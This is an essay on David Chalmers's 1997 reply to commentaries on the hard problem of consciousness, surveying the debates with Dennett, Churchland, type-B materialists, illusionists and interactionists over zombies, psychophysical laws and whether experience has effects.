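# David Chalmers's "Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness" (1997)

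## The hard problem and the exchange of 1995 to 1997

*Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, published in the Journal of Consciousness Studies in 1997, is the philosopher David Chalmers's reply to 26 commentaries on his 1995 article, *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. The earlier article argued that science could explain everything the brain does and still not explain why any of it comes with experience. Chalmers called explaining this the hard problem of consciousness, a name still in use. The reply defends the argument against materialists, who hold that everything in the world is physical, and develops his own view that experience is a basic feature of nature, connected to physical processes by laws.

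### The argument of 1995

People call a mental state conscious if the subject can report it, an action conscious if it is deliberate, and a patient conscious if she is awake. Chalmers distinguishes all of these from experience, or phenomenal consciousness, meaning what it is like for the subject to be in a mental state (the phrase "what it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel).

Take a shopper picking out a ripe tomato. Light reaches her retina, her visual system sorts the ripe fruit from the green, she says "that red one, please", and she reaches for it. There is also the way the red looks to her. The look is an experience. The sorting, speaking and reaching are functions, and Chalmers uses "function" broadly, for any causal role that a system might play in producing behaviour, whether or not anyone designed the system to play it. He lists seven phenomena that he takes to be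 functional:

- discriminating and categorizing stimuli, and reacting to them
- integrating information
- reporting mental states
- having access to one's own internal states
- focusing attention
- controlling behaviour deliberately
- being awake rather than asleep

The problems of explaining these are the "easy problems". They are easy only in a relative sense, since Chalmers expects them to take a century or two of difficult empirical work, but everyone knows what a solution would look like. It would identify the mechanism that performs the function, in neurons or in more abstract computational terms, and show how it works. If neuroscientists traced how the shopper's retina and cortex respond to different wavelengths, and how the result reaches the parts of her brain that produce speech, they would have explained how she reports the colour. It would make no sense to object that they had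 explained how she produces the reports but not her ability to report, because that ability consists in producing them.

Chalmers makes the same point with genes. Someone who grants that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but still asks what makes it a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". By contrast, someone who grants the whole story about the shopper's wavelengths and words can still ask, without misunderstanding anything, why this processing comes with a sensation of red when it might have gone on "in the dark". This further question is the hard problem. Chalmers uses the philosopher Joseph Levine's term "explanatory gap" for the distance between an account of the functions and an account of the experience.

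The argument behind the distinction runs roughly as follows.

1. A reductive explanation derives a phenomenon wholly from facts about simpler physical processes. Those facts concern structure and dynamics (what the parts are and how they change), and from them one can derive only more structure and more function.
2. Experience is conceptually distinct from structure and function. One can describe the shopper's processing in full, and add without contradiction that nothing looks like anything to her.
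3. So a reductive explanation of the processing, however complete, does not entail that she has any experience.

The second step carries most of the weight, and materialists have to either deny it or find a way to live with it.

Chalmers denies that explaining any function would, by itself, also explain experience. He still accepts that experience arises from the brain, allows that it may turn out to have an important cognitive role, and expects neuroscience to supply a large part of any theory of consciousness.

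Chalmers tries this out on two theories of the time. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that neural oscillations in the cortex, at 35 to 75 hertz, are the basis of consciousness, partly because cells that oscillate together might bind separate pieces of information into one object. That could explain how the shopper's brain joins the red to the round shape, but not why the joined information looks like something to her. The psychologist Bernard Baars had proposed a "global workspace", a kind of shared blackboard through which specialized unconscious processors exchange information. This could explain how the colour becomes available for speech, memory and reaching all at once. Chalmers stipulates that "awareness" means the availability of information for the global control of behaviour, including speech. Baars's theory is then a promising theory of awareness, but it leaves open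 why awareness should go with experience.

Chalmers complains that papers on consciousness often open with the mystery of experience and end with a theory of reportability. He concedes that this complaint does not really fit Crick and Koch. He quotes an interview in which Koch set aside subjective feelings, which might have no scientific solution, and proposed starting with visual awareness.

### The commentaries and the book

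Chalmers first gave the argument as a talk at a 1994 consciousness conference in Tucson, according to his annotated list of *papers on consciousness*. The journal printed the article in 1995 and most of the commentaries over that year and the next. In July 1997 MIT Press published the article, the 26 responses and the reply as a 422-page book, *Explaining Consciousness: The Hard Problem*, edited by Jonathan Shear. Chalmers notes on his page about the book, *explaining consciousness*, that most of the pieces came from the journal, but Crick and Koch's had appeared in Scientific American.

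The commentators included philosophers (Daniel Dennett, Patricia Churchland, Colin McGinn), neuroscientists (Crick, Koch, Benjamin Libet), psychologists (Baars, Max Velmans) and physicists (Roger Penrose, Henry Stapp). Shear sorts their papers into six groups in the *Table of Contents for Explaining Consciousness*. Six papers are "deflationary", meaning that they aim to minimize the problem or explain it away. Six more concern the explanatory gap. Four draw on physics, including one by Stuart Hameroff and Penrose, who link consciousness to quantum events in microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons. Three come from neuroscience and cognitive science, and four propose new basic ingredients of nature. The last three start from the first-person study of experience. Francisco Varela, for example, wants to combine disciplined attention to one's own experience with neuroscience.

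Chalmers divides the reply more simply, into three parts. The first answers the deflationary critics, including Dennett, Churchland, Thomas Clark and Valerie Hardcastle. The second answers nonreductive critics, who agree with him that materialist explanation falls short but think he has framed the problem badly or made it look too tractable. The third comments on the positive proposals in a much more relaxed tone. Chalmers describes himself as in the middle, with materialists on his right and the nonreductive critics on his left.

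Chalmers writes that people already knew what the hard problem was, and that he had added only "a catchy name", a slight rewording of points that philosophers knew well, and his own way of tackling them. The problem was indeed familiar. Brian McLaughlin, in *On the Problem of Consciousness*, collects earlier statements of it. Nagel wrote in 1974 that consciousness is what makes the mind-body problem intractable, McGinn called it the "hard nut" of that problem in 1989, and Galen Strawson wrote in 1994 that experience is the only hard part of it for materialists. But once the easy and hard questions had separate names, it became more difficult for an author to answer the easy one and appear to have answered the hard one.

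Josh Weisberg (2001) criticized the exchange in a review of *Explaining Consciousness*, finding too many articles in the book and too little depth in each. He also argued that if taking the hard problem seriously leads to panpsychism (the view that everything is conscious to some degree) or to a revision of physics, perhaps we should go back and ask whether consciousness is functional after all and just doesn't seem so from the inside. The strangeness of these answers is weak evidence against the question, but Weisberg also reasonably asked how Chalmers knows that experience is not a functional feature of the mind.

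### What counts as a function

Two of the nonreductive critics attacked the distinction by arguing that the easy problems are hard too. In *There Are No Easy Problems of Consciousness*, E. J. Lowe (1995) drew on Kant to argue that the capacity for conceptual thought is inseparable from the capacity for experience. A report expresses a thought, so if the shopper had no experience, the sounds "that red one, please" would be a report only in what Lowe calls a "jejune" sense, and explaining how she makes them would not explain reporting.

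Richard Warner reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Facing Ourselves* (1996) he endorses Chalmers's plan for a nonreductive theory, but he traces the mind-body problem to incorrigibility, which means that when a person's ability to recognize her own experiences is unimpaired, her beliefs about them cannot be wrong. Warner thinks physical science cannot accommodate this kind of necessary connection between a belief and what it is about. If the ability to report one's mental states includes having such beliefs, physical science cannot explain that ability either.

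Chalmers treats the dispute over reports as largely verbal. If Lowe does not want to call the sounds a report, one can call them a "pseudo-report". The easy problems are then to explain pseudo-reports, pseudo-discriminations and so on, which leaves the hard problem unchanged. Chalmers concedes to his critics that he would now reword the 1995 article's list of easy problems to make it clear that only functioning matters. This gives "function" a more exact sense. The function of reporting red is the causal chain from the light at the retina to the sounds at the mouth, and a description of it must not presuppose experience at any link.

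This works as a defence of the distinction, since Chalmers can replace any word that a critic finds loaded. It does not answer Lowe's claim about thought, and Chalmers does not claim that it does. He says that he is becoming more sympathetic to the idea that experience is the primary source of meaning, though he thinks the matter is far from settled. If Lowe is right, the easy problems cover less of the mind than one would have guessed in 1995, because explaining pseudo-beliefs would not explain beliefs.

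Chalmers's disagreement with Warner is more substantive. He agrees that some beliefs about experience cannot be wrong, such as the belief that one is conscious right now. But he suspects that the word "unimpaired" makes Warner's general claim nearly empty, because an unimpaired belief about an experience may be correct by definition. He also has his own account of how a belief could be infallible. When the shopper attends to the look of the tomato and thinks "I am having *this* experience", the look itself is part of her concept, so the concept cannot fail to apply to it. A materialist could perhaps say the same, so Chalmers is not convinced that incorrigibility is what makes the problem hard.

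Lowe, Velmans and Libet similarly objected to Chalmers's use of "awareness", a mental-sounding word, for something that need not involve experience. He kept the word because he had no better one.

### Zombies and two kinds of possibility

A creature that made only pseudo-reports would be a zombie. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined being that duplicates a conscious one but has no experience. It may be a physical duplicate, identical atom for atom, or a functional duplicate, with the same causal organization. The shopper's zombie twin sorts the tomatoes, remarks on how vivid the red is and reaches for the ripest, but there is nothing it is like to be her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003), few people, if any, think that zombies exist, but many hold that they are conceivable and some that they are possible. If they are possible, physicalism (another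 name for materialism) seems to be false.

Something is logically possible if one can describe it without contradiction, and naturally possible if the laws of our world allow it. A stone that falls upward when dropped is logically possible but naturally impossible. A stone that is both heavier and lighter than another stone is impossible in both senses. Chalmers thinks zombies, like the stone that falls upward, are logically possible but naturally impossible. He thinks that laws of nature connect experience with physical processes, so that in our world anyone with the shopper's brain, in the same state, sees red as she does. Without such laws, in his view, the physical facts would not rule zombies out.

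Philosophers often put the question in terms of a third notion, metaphysical possibility, which covers every way things could have been. Sepetyi (2017) warns against confusing this with natural possibility. Philosophers also dispute whether everything one can coherently conceive is metaphysically possible, and one kind of materialism requires that some coherently conceivable things are metaphysically impossible.

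### The map of five choices

Chalmers thinks the symposium is less sprawling than it looks. Without the verbal disagreements, he says, a small number of "choice points" remain, and he ends the reply by listing five.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1. After science has explained the functions, does anything about consciousness remain to explain? | **No:** type-A materialism. **Yes:** all the positions below. |
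| 2. Is the bridge between physical processes and experience an identity? | **Yes:** type-B materialism. Experience is conceptually distinct from function but is still physical, usually through an identity that science discovers empirically. **No:** experience, or something from which experience is made, is fundamental. Chalmers's version of this is naturalistic dualism, on which laws tie experience to physical processes. |
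| 3. Is physics causally closed, so that every physical event has a complete physical explanation? | **No:** interactionism. Experience is non-physical and affects physical events. **Yes:** go on to question 4. |
| 4. Does experience lie inside or outside the causal network that physics describes? | **Outside:** epiphenomenalism. Experience has no effect on the physical world. **Inside:** Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell. Physics describes only what matter does, and the inner nature of matter is experience or something from which experience is made. |
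| 5. What are the psychophysical laws, the laws that say which physical processes go with which experiences? | Open. Chalmers has proposals of his own, and so do several commentators. |

Chalmers finds the case for new, irreducible properties hard to resist, which settles the first two questions for him. He leaves the third open and the fourth even more so. The fifth is in his view the "meatiest" and the most straightforwardly scientific, because researchers can do much of the work on it without settling questions two to four. A type-A materialist stops at the first row, but type-B materialists also need an answer to the fifth question, since they must say which physical processes go with which experiences, even if they call the connections identities.

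## Whether functions or identities can explain experience

Chalmers finds that Daniel Dennett is the only commentator who says openly that the functions are all there is to explain. He counts Patricia Churchland as a type-A materialist too, but less confidently, because she never quite says this. He classes Thomas Clark and Valerie Hardcastle as type-B materialists because they identify experience with a physical or functional process in the brain.

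### Dennett's case

Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, imagines a vitalist, someone who thinks that life requires an ingredient beyond chemistry. The vitalist tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are only the easy problems. Solving them all would still leave the hard problem, life itself, since he can imagine something that does all these things and isn't alive. Dennett thinks the vitalist can't really imagine this, because being alive is nothing over and above such activities. Chalmers agrees that the vitalist is confused, so in Dennett's view Chalmers needs to argue that his own question is any better.

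Dennett also invents a neuroscientist called Crock, who says he has explained much about vision but has not yet addressed perception, the actual analysis of what comes in through the eyes. Dennett objects that this analysis begins on the retina, so anyone who leaves it until last has already misdescribed how vision works. Crock's "hard" problem of perception disappears as researchers explain vision piece by piece. Dennett wants them to treat the redness of red the same way and break it into functions from the start.

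Dennett looks into his own mind and finds delight and dismay, sinking feelings of foreboding, an ability to conjure up fantasies, an inability to keep more than a few things in mind at once, and tears at the memory of a loved one's death. He takes all of these to be functions, or dispositions to perform them. He writes that without them, nothing would be left except "a weird conviction (in some people)" that some indescribable quality remains.

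Finally, Dennett attacks the proposal to treat experience as fundamental, alongside mass, charge and space-time. He compares it to "cutism", the theory that cuteness is a fundamental property because some things are just plain cute and one can imagine somebody who functions exactly as if cute but isn't. Dennett objects that physicists had independent evidence that drove them to their basic categories, whereas Chalmers's only evidence for experience is his belief in it.

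### Chalmers on life, heat and light

Chalmers replies that there never was a hard problem of life. Vitalists doubted that a merely physical system could reproduce or adapt, but they did not ask why reproduction was accompanied by life. Dennett partly concedes this when he says that real vitalists were better off than cutists because they had phenomena, such as metabolism and self-repair, that they hoped their life-element would explain. Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, recalls a possible exception, a high-school biology teacher who asked how life itself could emerge from bits of protein, fat and sugar. But he is only one example, and he may have had the functions in mind as well.

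Chalmers treats heat the same way. A theory of heat has to account for the expansion of metals, the lighting of fires, the transfer of heat between substances, and the way heat feels. Molecular motion explains all of these except the feeling, which physicists reasonably left for a theory of consciousness. The philosopher Paul Churchland had imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who insists that electromagnetic theory leaves out "luminescence". The sceptic appeals to a blind scientist who doesn't know what seeing is like, and to a universe physically identical to ours in which everything is dark. Chalmers points out that a universe with all the same electromagnetic waves could be dark only in the sense that nobody in it has the experience of seeing. Any plausibility the example has comes from experience, so it cannot help to explain experience away.

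Chalmers seems to me right that the analogies fail to show that the question about experience is confused, but this doesn't advance his case much. He explains their failure in general by saying that we observe only structure and function in external objects and have access to something more in our own case, but Dennett denies that we have this further access.

Chalmers answers the subtraction test with an example from Gregg Rosenberg, another commentator. Colours have hue, saturation and brightness. Subtracting the hue plausibly leaves nothing significant of how the colour looks, but it doesn't follow that colour is only hue. Experience might likewise require functions without consisting of them. Chalmers also finds Dennett's inventory oddly selective. When he introspects, he notices the visual field and the feel of an emotion long before he notices an ability to be moved to tears.

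As for independent evidence, Chalmers says that experience is one of the things a theory has to explain, not something he postulates to explain something else. He adds that he would like to see Dennett's independent evidence for space and time, since the evidence for them seems to be entirely spatial and temporal.

### Churchland's two charges

Churchland accuses defenders of the hard problem of arguing from ignorance. On this account, they conclude that because science does not understand consciousness now, it never will, or never in physical terms. Saying "I cannot imagine how neurons could do it" only describes the limits of the speaker's imagination. Scientists have also guessed badly about which problems are hard. They thought an irregularity in Mercury's orbit was a nuisance that more data would clear up, but it took Einstein to explain it. Working out the composition of the stars looked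 hopeless, because nobody could collect a sample, until spectral analysis made it fairly simple. Many biologists expected to solve protein folding before heredity, but the discovery of how DNA's bases pair up explained heredity first.

Churchland's second charge is that Chalmers draws his line in the wrong place when he separates consciousness from attention, memory and motor control. Some theories make attention and short-term memory crucial elements of consciousness, and there is evidence for them. For example, awake people can miss a stimulus and then become aware of it when their attention shifts. Churchland says these theories should be rejected only on evidence, not ruled out in advance by a definition. She compares Chalmers's line to the medieval division between physics below the moon and physics above it. She also doubts that anyone knows the easy problems are easier. People can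 produce a recognizable signature with either hand, a foot or the mouth, for instance, and neuroscientists could not say how the brain represents it.

Chalmers answers that none of his premises has the form "we don't know" or "I can't imagine". His claim is about what would count as an explanation. Nobody knows the mechanism that combines information from the senses to control movement, but finding it would guarantee an explanation of that ability. There is no such guarantee for experience. He also draws the line in a different place than Churchland supposes. He draws it within attention, between what attention does and what attending is like, so he can accept all her evidence that attention and experience go together.

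This answers the charge as she states it. But a version of it survives, because the argument needs the premise that the concept of experience is not functional, and we might understand that concept poorly. Churchland borrows a comparison from Francis Crick, in which someone might say he can imagine a gas whose molecules move fast but which isn't hot. He would be wrong, and he would not discover his mistake by imagining the gas.

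### Who begs the question

Chalmers thinks Dennett argues in a circle, because Dennett looks at himself as if from outside, where reactions and abilities are most of what there is to see, and then reports finding nothing else. But Chalmers admits that there would be "some justice" in the same complaint against him. All his arguments take for granted consciousness in a sense that he has already distinguished from discrimination, integration and report, and Dennett presumably rejects that starting point. *Why are we still being hornswoggled*, a later defence of Dennett and Churchland, argues that every argument for a uniquely hard phenomenon assumes that there is one.

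Chalmers tries to break the tie by appealing to the burden of proof. In informal surveys, he says, a large majority thought that something more than functions needs explaining, "even at Tufts", Dennett's own university. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, provides better figures. Of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered its question on whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, about 62% accepted or leaned towards yes, and 30% accepted or leaned towards no. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the figures are rough, but they support Chalmers's claim about the default view. Still, 30% is a large minority for a position that, as he puts it, seems at first glance "to simply deny a manifest fact about us".

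I think the burden does fall on Dennett, and that he could meet it by explaining why people are so convinced of something that isn't there. His 1996 commentary calls the conviction weird but doesn't explain it.

### Explaining the conviction

Illusionism is the view that consciousness is or involves an illusion of introspection. The philosopher Keith Frankish gave this older idea its name. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, described the task illusionists face in neutral terms, as the "meta-problem" of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. Saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, so explaining why people say it is strictly one of the easy problems.

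Suppose researchers find the mechanism behind such remarks, and their explanation doesn't mention experience. People would then be disposed to say and judge the same things whether or not they had any experience, which seems to leave them little reason to trust those judgements. Chalmers considers such debunking arguments the best case for illusionism, and says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. He rejects illusionism because he holds that consciousness is real and that explaining our judgements about it does not explain it. He still expects us to learn about consciousness itself from the mechanisms, since it may play a part in them or they may be its basis.

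Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, sketches the missing explanation. The eye converts light into nerve signals, and nothing in the brain converts them back into colour. The brain represents red without anything in it being red. We have access to what our representations are about but not to the medium that carries them, so we imagine a ghostly medium with the properties of the things represented, such as an inner redness. Dennett calls the resulting belief in qualia (intrinsic felt qualities) "a theorist's illusion".

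In place of qualia, Dennett suggests something like the "virtual glue" in Donald Knuth's typesetting program TeX. The glue holds words together on the line and stretches to fill the space, though nothing in the computer is sticky. Similarly, a "virtual paint" in the brain could do whatever we think qualia do. To find out what this paint is, he says, researchers should ask what he calls the hard question: once something enters consciousness, "then what happens?"

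This is much better than the 1996 subtraction test because it offers a possible explanation of where the conviction comes from. Dennett himself calls the idea of virtual machines in the brain a very promising hunch. A realist can accept that there is no red paint in the shopper's head, physical or nonphysical, and still insist that the tomato looks red to her. Illusionists have to say that this "looking" is only a matter of what she is disposed to judge and do. The two sides still disagree on this point as they did in 1997, but illusionists now have a research programme that could strengthen their case.

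### Adding an identity

*What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* maintains that illusionists and anti-physicalists have always been right that there is no stable middle ground between them. Type-B materialists hold such a middle position, which attracted Chalmers for many years before he decided that it could not work. His argument against it builds on his 1995 argument. Type-B materialists agree that experience is conceptually distinct from structure and function. If physics yields only structure and function, they have to add something to the physical facts, such as the statement that seeing red is a certain activity in the visual cortex. This identity does not follow from the physical facts either, so they have to treat it as primitive, meaning that nothing deeper explains it.

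Chalmers thinks that such primitive links occur elsewhere in nature only as fundamental laws. A geneticist does not need a "Genetic Identity Hypothesis" to get from DNA to genes, because anyone who understands the word "gene" can work out the connection from what DNA does. Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary, who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, could work it out too. But she could not work out what red looks like from facts about the visual cortex.

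Clark argues in *Function and Phenomenology* (1995) that Chalmers created the gap between brain processes and experience himself by asking why experience "arises from" those processes, as if it were something separate. If experience simply is a set of functions that carry information and control behaviour, nothing arises. Clark adds that this is the simplest hypothesis and that it explains why the structure of colour experience matches the structure of colour processing. Chalmers replies that one can drop "arises from" and ask why certain physical systems are conscious. He says this question assumes nothing about whether experience is distinct from physical processes, and that an identity nobody can derive doesn't answer it.

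Clark's second answer, which fits the type-B label less well, is to deny that experiences have an intrinsic quality. He holds that red depends on contrast with other colours, so somebody who grew up in an entirely red world would have no experience of red as a colour. Clark admits that if "phenomenally conscious" means having an intrinsic nature, the question of why these functions are conscious "stands unanswered". The identity closes the gap only once he has denied the intrinsic quality that created it, and that denial needs the kind of argument that Chalmers demanded from Dennett.

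Hardcastle, in *The Why of Consciousness*, imagines a "water-mysterian" who accepts all of chemistry but still asks why water is H2O and couldn't have been something else. Hardcastle would have nothing to say to such a person, and has little to say to Chalmers. Chalmers objects that the water-mysterian asks the wrong question. A reductive explanation shows how the behaviour of the whole follows from its parts, as water's behaviour follows from its molecules, so it doesn't matter whether water or life could have been made of something else.

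Chalmers also says that Hardcastle treats her identity as a brute fact. She denies this, and calls it "perverse metaphysics" to treat a relatively parochial biological fact as brute. She says water seems unmysterious because chemists can fit it into the large framework of atomic theory, and she expects a similar framework for mind and brain. As evidence, she cites correlations between brain and experience, such as the loss of the ability to perceive colour, shape or motion after damage to particular areas of cortex. But these correlations fit a law linking brain and experience as well as they fit an identity, and she does not explain how the larger framework would let anyone derive the identity. For now, her denial rests on what she expects neuroscience to find.

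### Do other identities follow from physics?

The contrast with genes and water depends on the claim that ordinary identities can be derived, at least in principle. Block and Stalnaker (1999) disputed this claim in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*. They argued that scientists accept that water is H2O because this identity makes for the simplest and most explanatory overall theory, not because they deduce it from microphysics plus an analysis of the word "water". If reductive explanation never depended on such a deduction, the lack of one for experience does not show that experience is special.

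Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that the deduction doesn't require a definition of "water". It is enough that someone who has the concept and knows all the relevant facts about a world could tell which stuff in it is water. She may reason partly from simplicity, but she needs no further observations. Their version includes facts about experience and the thinker's own place in the world among the relevant facts, so it is more careful than the 1997 claim that water's identity follows straightforwardly from physics. It leaves the contrast roughly intact if one accepts their picture of concepts, which many philosophers don't. Thomas Polger, another critic, observes that people still disagree about exactly what the arguments are.

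Another objection is that identities don't need this sort of support. David Papineau had argued that nobody explains why Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain; he just is. Chalmers answers that one could at least derive the identity from the physical facts. In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, Papineau attributes the impression of a gap to a stubborn intuition that dualism is true. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, Papineau (2019) adds that the conceptual gap was never a plausible explanation of why people find consciousness so puzzling. He may be right about the psychology, but that doesn't settle whether the intuition is false.

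### Kripke and necessity

Type-B materialists also have to explain why zombies are impossible, since they usually grant that zombies are conceivable. Many appeal to Saul Kripke, who argued in the 1970s that some necessary truths can be known only through observation. The standard example is "water is H2O." Chemists had to discover this, but given that it is true, nothing could be water without being H2O. Perhaps a zombie is like water that isn't H2O, which we can seem to conceive of but which is impossible.

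Chalmers thinks this misreads Kripke. If the lakes of some world were filled with a clear liquid of another composition, XYZ, Kripke's argument would show only that we shouldn't call the liquid water, not that the world is impossible. Similarly, one may decide that "consciousness" names a brain process, so that the zombie world contains consciousness by definition, but a physical duplicate of our world in which nothing feels like anything remains as possible as before. To exclude it, the materialist needs a much stronger necessity, one that rules out a coherent world itself, and Chalmers sees no reason to believe in any such necessity.

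Theology offers a possible counterexample to the claim that whatever is conceivable is possible. People seem able to conceive both of a God who exists necessarily and of there being no God, but these can't both be possible. Whether anyone really conceives of a necessary being is disputed. Even if the example fails, Chalmers overstated things in 1997 when he called it "well-established" that Kripke's work cannot save materialism. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 37% of philosophers held or leaned towards the type-B view that zombies are conceivable but not possible, against 24% who thought them possible and 16% who thought them inconceivable.

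Its defenders have since worked mostly on the phenomenal concept strategy. According to Foerster's dissertation, they accept a gap between physical truths and truths about experience, but attribute it to something special about our concepts of consciousness rather than about consciousness itself. For example, we might think about the look of red by having or recalling that experience. No physical description would then lead us to the same thought, even if the description and the thought were about the same brain state.

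In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) answers with a dilemma about whatever special feature these concepts have. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate that lacks the feature, physics doesn't explain it. If we can't, zombies have the feature too, and since they lack our knowledge of experience, it can't account for that knowledge. A materialist's best reply is probably to accept the second option and deny that the zombie's situation differs from ours in the way Chalmers supposes.

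Colin McGinn offers materialists another option. He suggests that there may be a concept that would let us deduce experience from the physical facts, but that human minds cannot grasp it. Chalmers replies that if this concept is about structure and function, it leaves the same gap as every other such concept. Physics as we know it does not entail any other kind of concept, so McGinn would have to add something to physics.

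Chalmers ends his discussion of type-B materialism by saying that its defenders will have to do what he proposes to do himself. They will have to find primitive bridging principles by matching brain processes with reports of experience, and then make these principles as simple as possible. If they want to call the principles identities instead of laws, he writes, "after a while I will stop arguing with them". But the choice matters to the question of whether experience has effects, which he passes over here. If pain is a brain process, then pain pulls the hand off the stove, because the brain process does, whereas a law connecting pain with a brain process leaves open whether the pain does anything.

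## Experience as fundamental, and what it could cause

Naturalistic dualism treats the connection between pain and the brain as a law of nature. In 1995 Chalmers modelled the idea on the history of electromagnetism. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electric and magnetic effects by the mechanical processes they already knew, so James Clerk Maxwell and others accepted electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and looked for their laws. Chalmers proposes to treat experience the same way, as a basic feature of the world with its own laws. This is dualism because experience goes beyond what physics describes, but it involves no soul and no exception to any physical law. On this view, nobody could say why experience exists at all, but physicists can't say why matter exists either, and nobody counts this against their theories.

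The comparison between experience and charge is imperfect in an important way. Physicists accepted charge because it explained motions that mechanics could not account for. Adding psychophysical laws of the kind Chalmers described in 1995 changes no prediction in physics. The reason for adding experience is that we have it, and what it does, if anything, becomes a separate problem.

### Whether a law can explain experience

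Eugene Mills (1996), in *Giving up on the hard problem of consciousness*, agrees that no reductive account can explain experience, but objects that Chalmers's theory can't either, because it takes the relation between physical processes and experience as fundamental and so leaves it unexplained. As Chalmers reports the objection, the theory's laws would be at best a sophisticated set of correlations, and finding those was always an easy problem. Explaining experience with them would be like explaining why a sheep is black by saying that it belongs to the class of black things. Mills concludes that the hard problem is insoluble, though he doesn't think this makes consciousness a less respectable part of nature.

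Chalmers answers with the legend of Newton and the apple. Newton explained the fall of every apple by one simple force, rather than compiling tables of how long apples take to fall from various heights. Some of his contemporaries rightly objected that he had not explained why the force should exist, but we still think he explained why the apple fell. An explanation can rest on something unexplained if that is far simpler than the data. The remark about the sheep fails this test, because the class of black things is no simpler than the fact it is meant to explain. "Brain state B yields experience E" and "certain oscillations yield consciousness" also fail. Chalmers says that if Mills accepts only an account of what experience consists of in physical terms, he has defined the hard problem as an "impossible problem".

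This shows that a theory built on laws could explain experience. But nobody has yet found a psychophysical law as simple and as powerful an explanation as Newton's, so "a set of correlations" is a fair description of what researchers have for now.

Mark Price, another commentator, suggested that the explanatory gap is less special than it looks, because we never see why one event has to cause another and in most cases have got used to it. Chalmers likes the comparison and uses it in his own argument. An engineer can explain why pressing a remote control turned on the television by describing the signal and the circuits, but her explanation ends with the laws of electromagnetism, which could have been different and which nobody can explain further. There is no such gap between biochemistry and life because, given the biochemical facts, life could not be absent. So if the gap between brain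 and experience is like the one between button and screen, it comes from basic laws that could have been different, as naturalistic dualists believe.

The comparison shows that we should expect an explanatory gap if Chalmers is right. But materialists who trace the gap to our concepts of experience would expect one too, so the comparison doesn't establish that the gap arises because experience is fundamental.

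### What a finished theory would do

Chalmers says that with a finished theory, a researcher should be able to apply the laws to all the physical facts about the shopper's brain and derive a precise description of her experience, including the shade of red, the round shape and its place in her visual field. He says that no theory yet allows this. Researchers may first need a formal language for describing experiences, perhaps a geometrical or informational one, and even then they may struggle to get the simplest familiar cases right.

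In the meantime, Chalmers expects most of the work to concern large-scale regularities. One candidate, from Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, is that we experience whatever is in the workspace. Baars suggested in conversation that psychologists could accept this as a brute fact. Chalmers has some sympathy with this, but points out that Baars would be adding a principle to the facts about processing, as naturalistic dualists do. Chalmers also wants simpler laws to explain the principle.

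Finding laws of this kind requires data about experience as well as about the brain. Chalmers therefore welcomes the disciplined introspection of Francisco Varela's "neurophenomenology", but he sees three difficulties with it. Attending to an experience changes it, our vocabulary for experiences comes mostly from our vocabulary for external things, and our judgements about experience can be wrong. He worries least about the third, since scientists also misjudge external things and can still study them well enough.

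### Whether experience could be idle

When someone touches a hot stove, signals travel along her nerves, muscles contract and the hand pulls away. If physics is causally closed, a story of this kind explains the movement completely, and the pain seems to have nothing left to do. Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, sets out the argument that materialists draw from this:

1. Experiences are causally relevant to physical events.
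2. Every physical event that has a cause has a full causal explanation in physical terms.
3. If so, anything that is causally relevant to physical events must itself hold wholly in virtue of physical facts. Otherwise many events would have two independent causes, each sufficient by itself.
4. So experience holds wholly in virtue of physical facts, and materialism is true.

Epiphenomenalists reject the first premise. In the 1997 reply Chalmers calls their view counterintuitive and inelegant, with experience "dangling" from the physical world as an extra, but he finds no clear fatal flaw in it. Our evidence that pain moves the hand is mostly that the movement regularly follows the pain. An epiphenomenalist can explain this by saying that a brain process causes the movement and also, by a psychophysical law, produces the pain. The commentator David Hodgson appeals to common sense, which Chalmers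 thinks creates a presumption against epiphenomenalism but doesn't refute it. Evolution poses little difficulty either. Natural selection favours certain brain processes, and if the laws connect those processes with experience, experience evolves alongside them.

Richard Warner objects that psychophysical laws would violate the conservation laws of physics, because producing an experience would have to use up some physical quantity. Chalmers sees no reason why it should, since a physical process could meet the condition for an experience without losing any physical quantity.

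The hardest case for epiphenomenalists is our talk about experience. On their view, when the shopper says how vivid the red looks, the vividness does not help cause her words. Chalmers admits that this is "at least very odd". Some philosophers argue that, if so, we could not know about our experiences or refer to them. Chalmers replies that we are related to our own experiences much more closely than by causation. If the look of the tomato is part of the shopper's thought, as in his account of infallible beliefs, the thought is about that look whether or not the look caused it.

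This may explain how the shopper's thought could be true, but it leaves a coincidence. Her zombie twin makes the same remark for the same physical reasons, so the shopper's remark fits her experience only through luck or well-chosen laws. In 2013 Chalmers listed such "special coincidences" among the drawbacks of epiphenomenalism.

### Quantum mechanics and the quantum zombie

Interactionists reject the second premise, and their best hope is quantum mechanics. A quantum particle need not have a definite position. Its wave function can combine several positions in a superposition, but a measurement always finds just one. On the usual account, the wave function changes smoothly and predictably until someone makes a measurement, when it "collapses" at random into a definite state. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, and some deny that collapse happens at all.

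The physicist Henry Stapp holds that consciousness causes the collapse of the quantum wave function. Hodgson holds that consciousness settles some of the outcomes that quantum mechanics seems to leave to chance. Chalmers takes these views seriously, partly because the presence of experience may be the only non-arbitrary way to tell a measurement from any other physical event. He also finds their unpopularity circular, since philosophers reject interactionism because they think it conflicts with physics, while physicists reject these interpretations because they are dualist. He says he leans towards Hugh Everett's interpretation, which has no collapse, on most days, towards collapse by consciousness about two days a week, and towards David Bohm's interpretation on Sundays.

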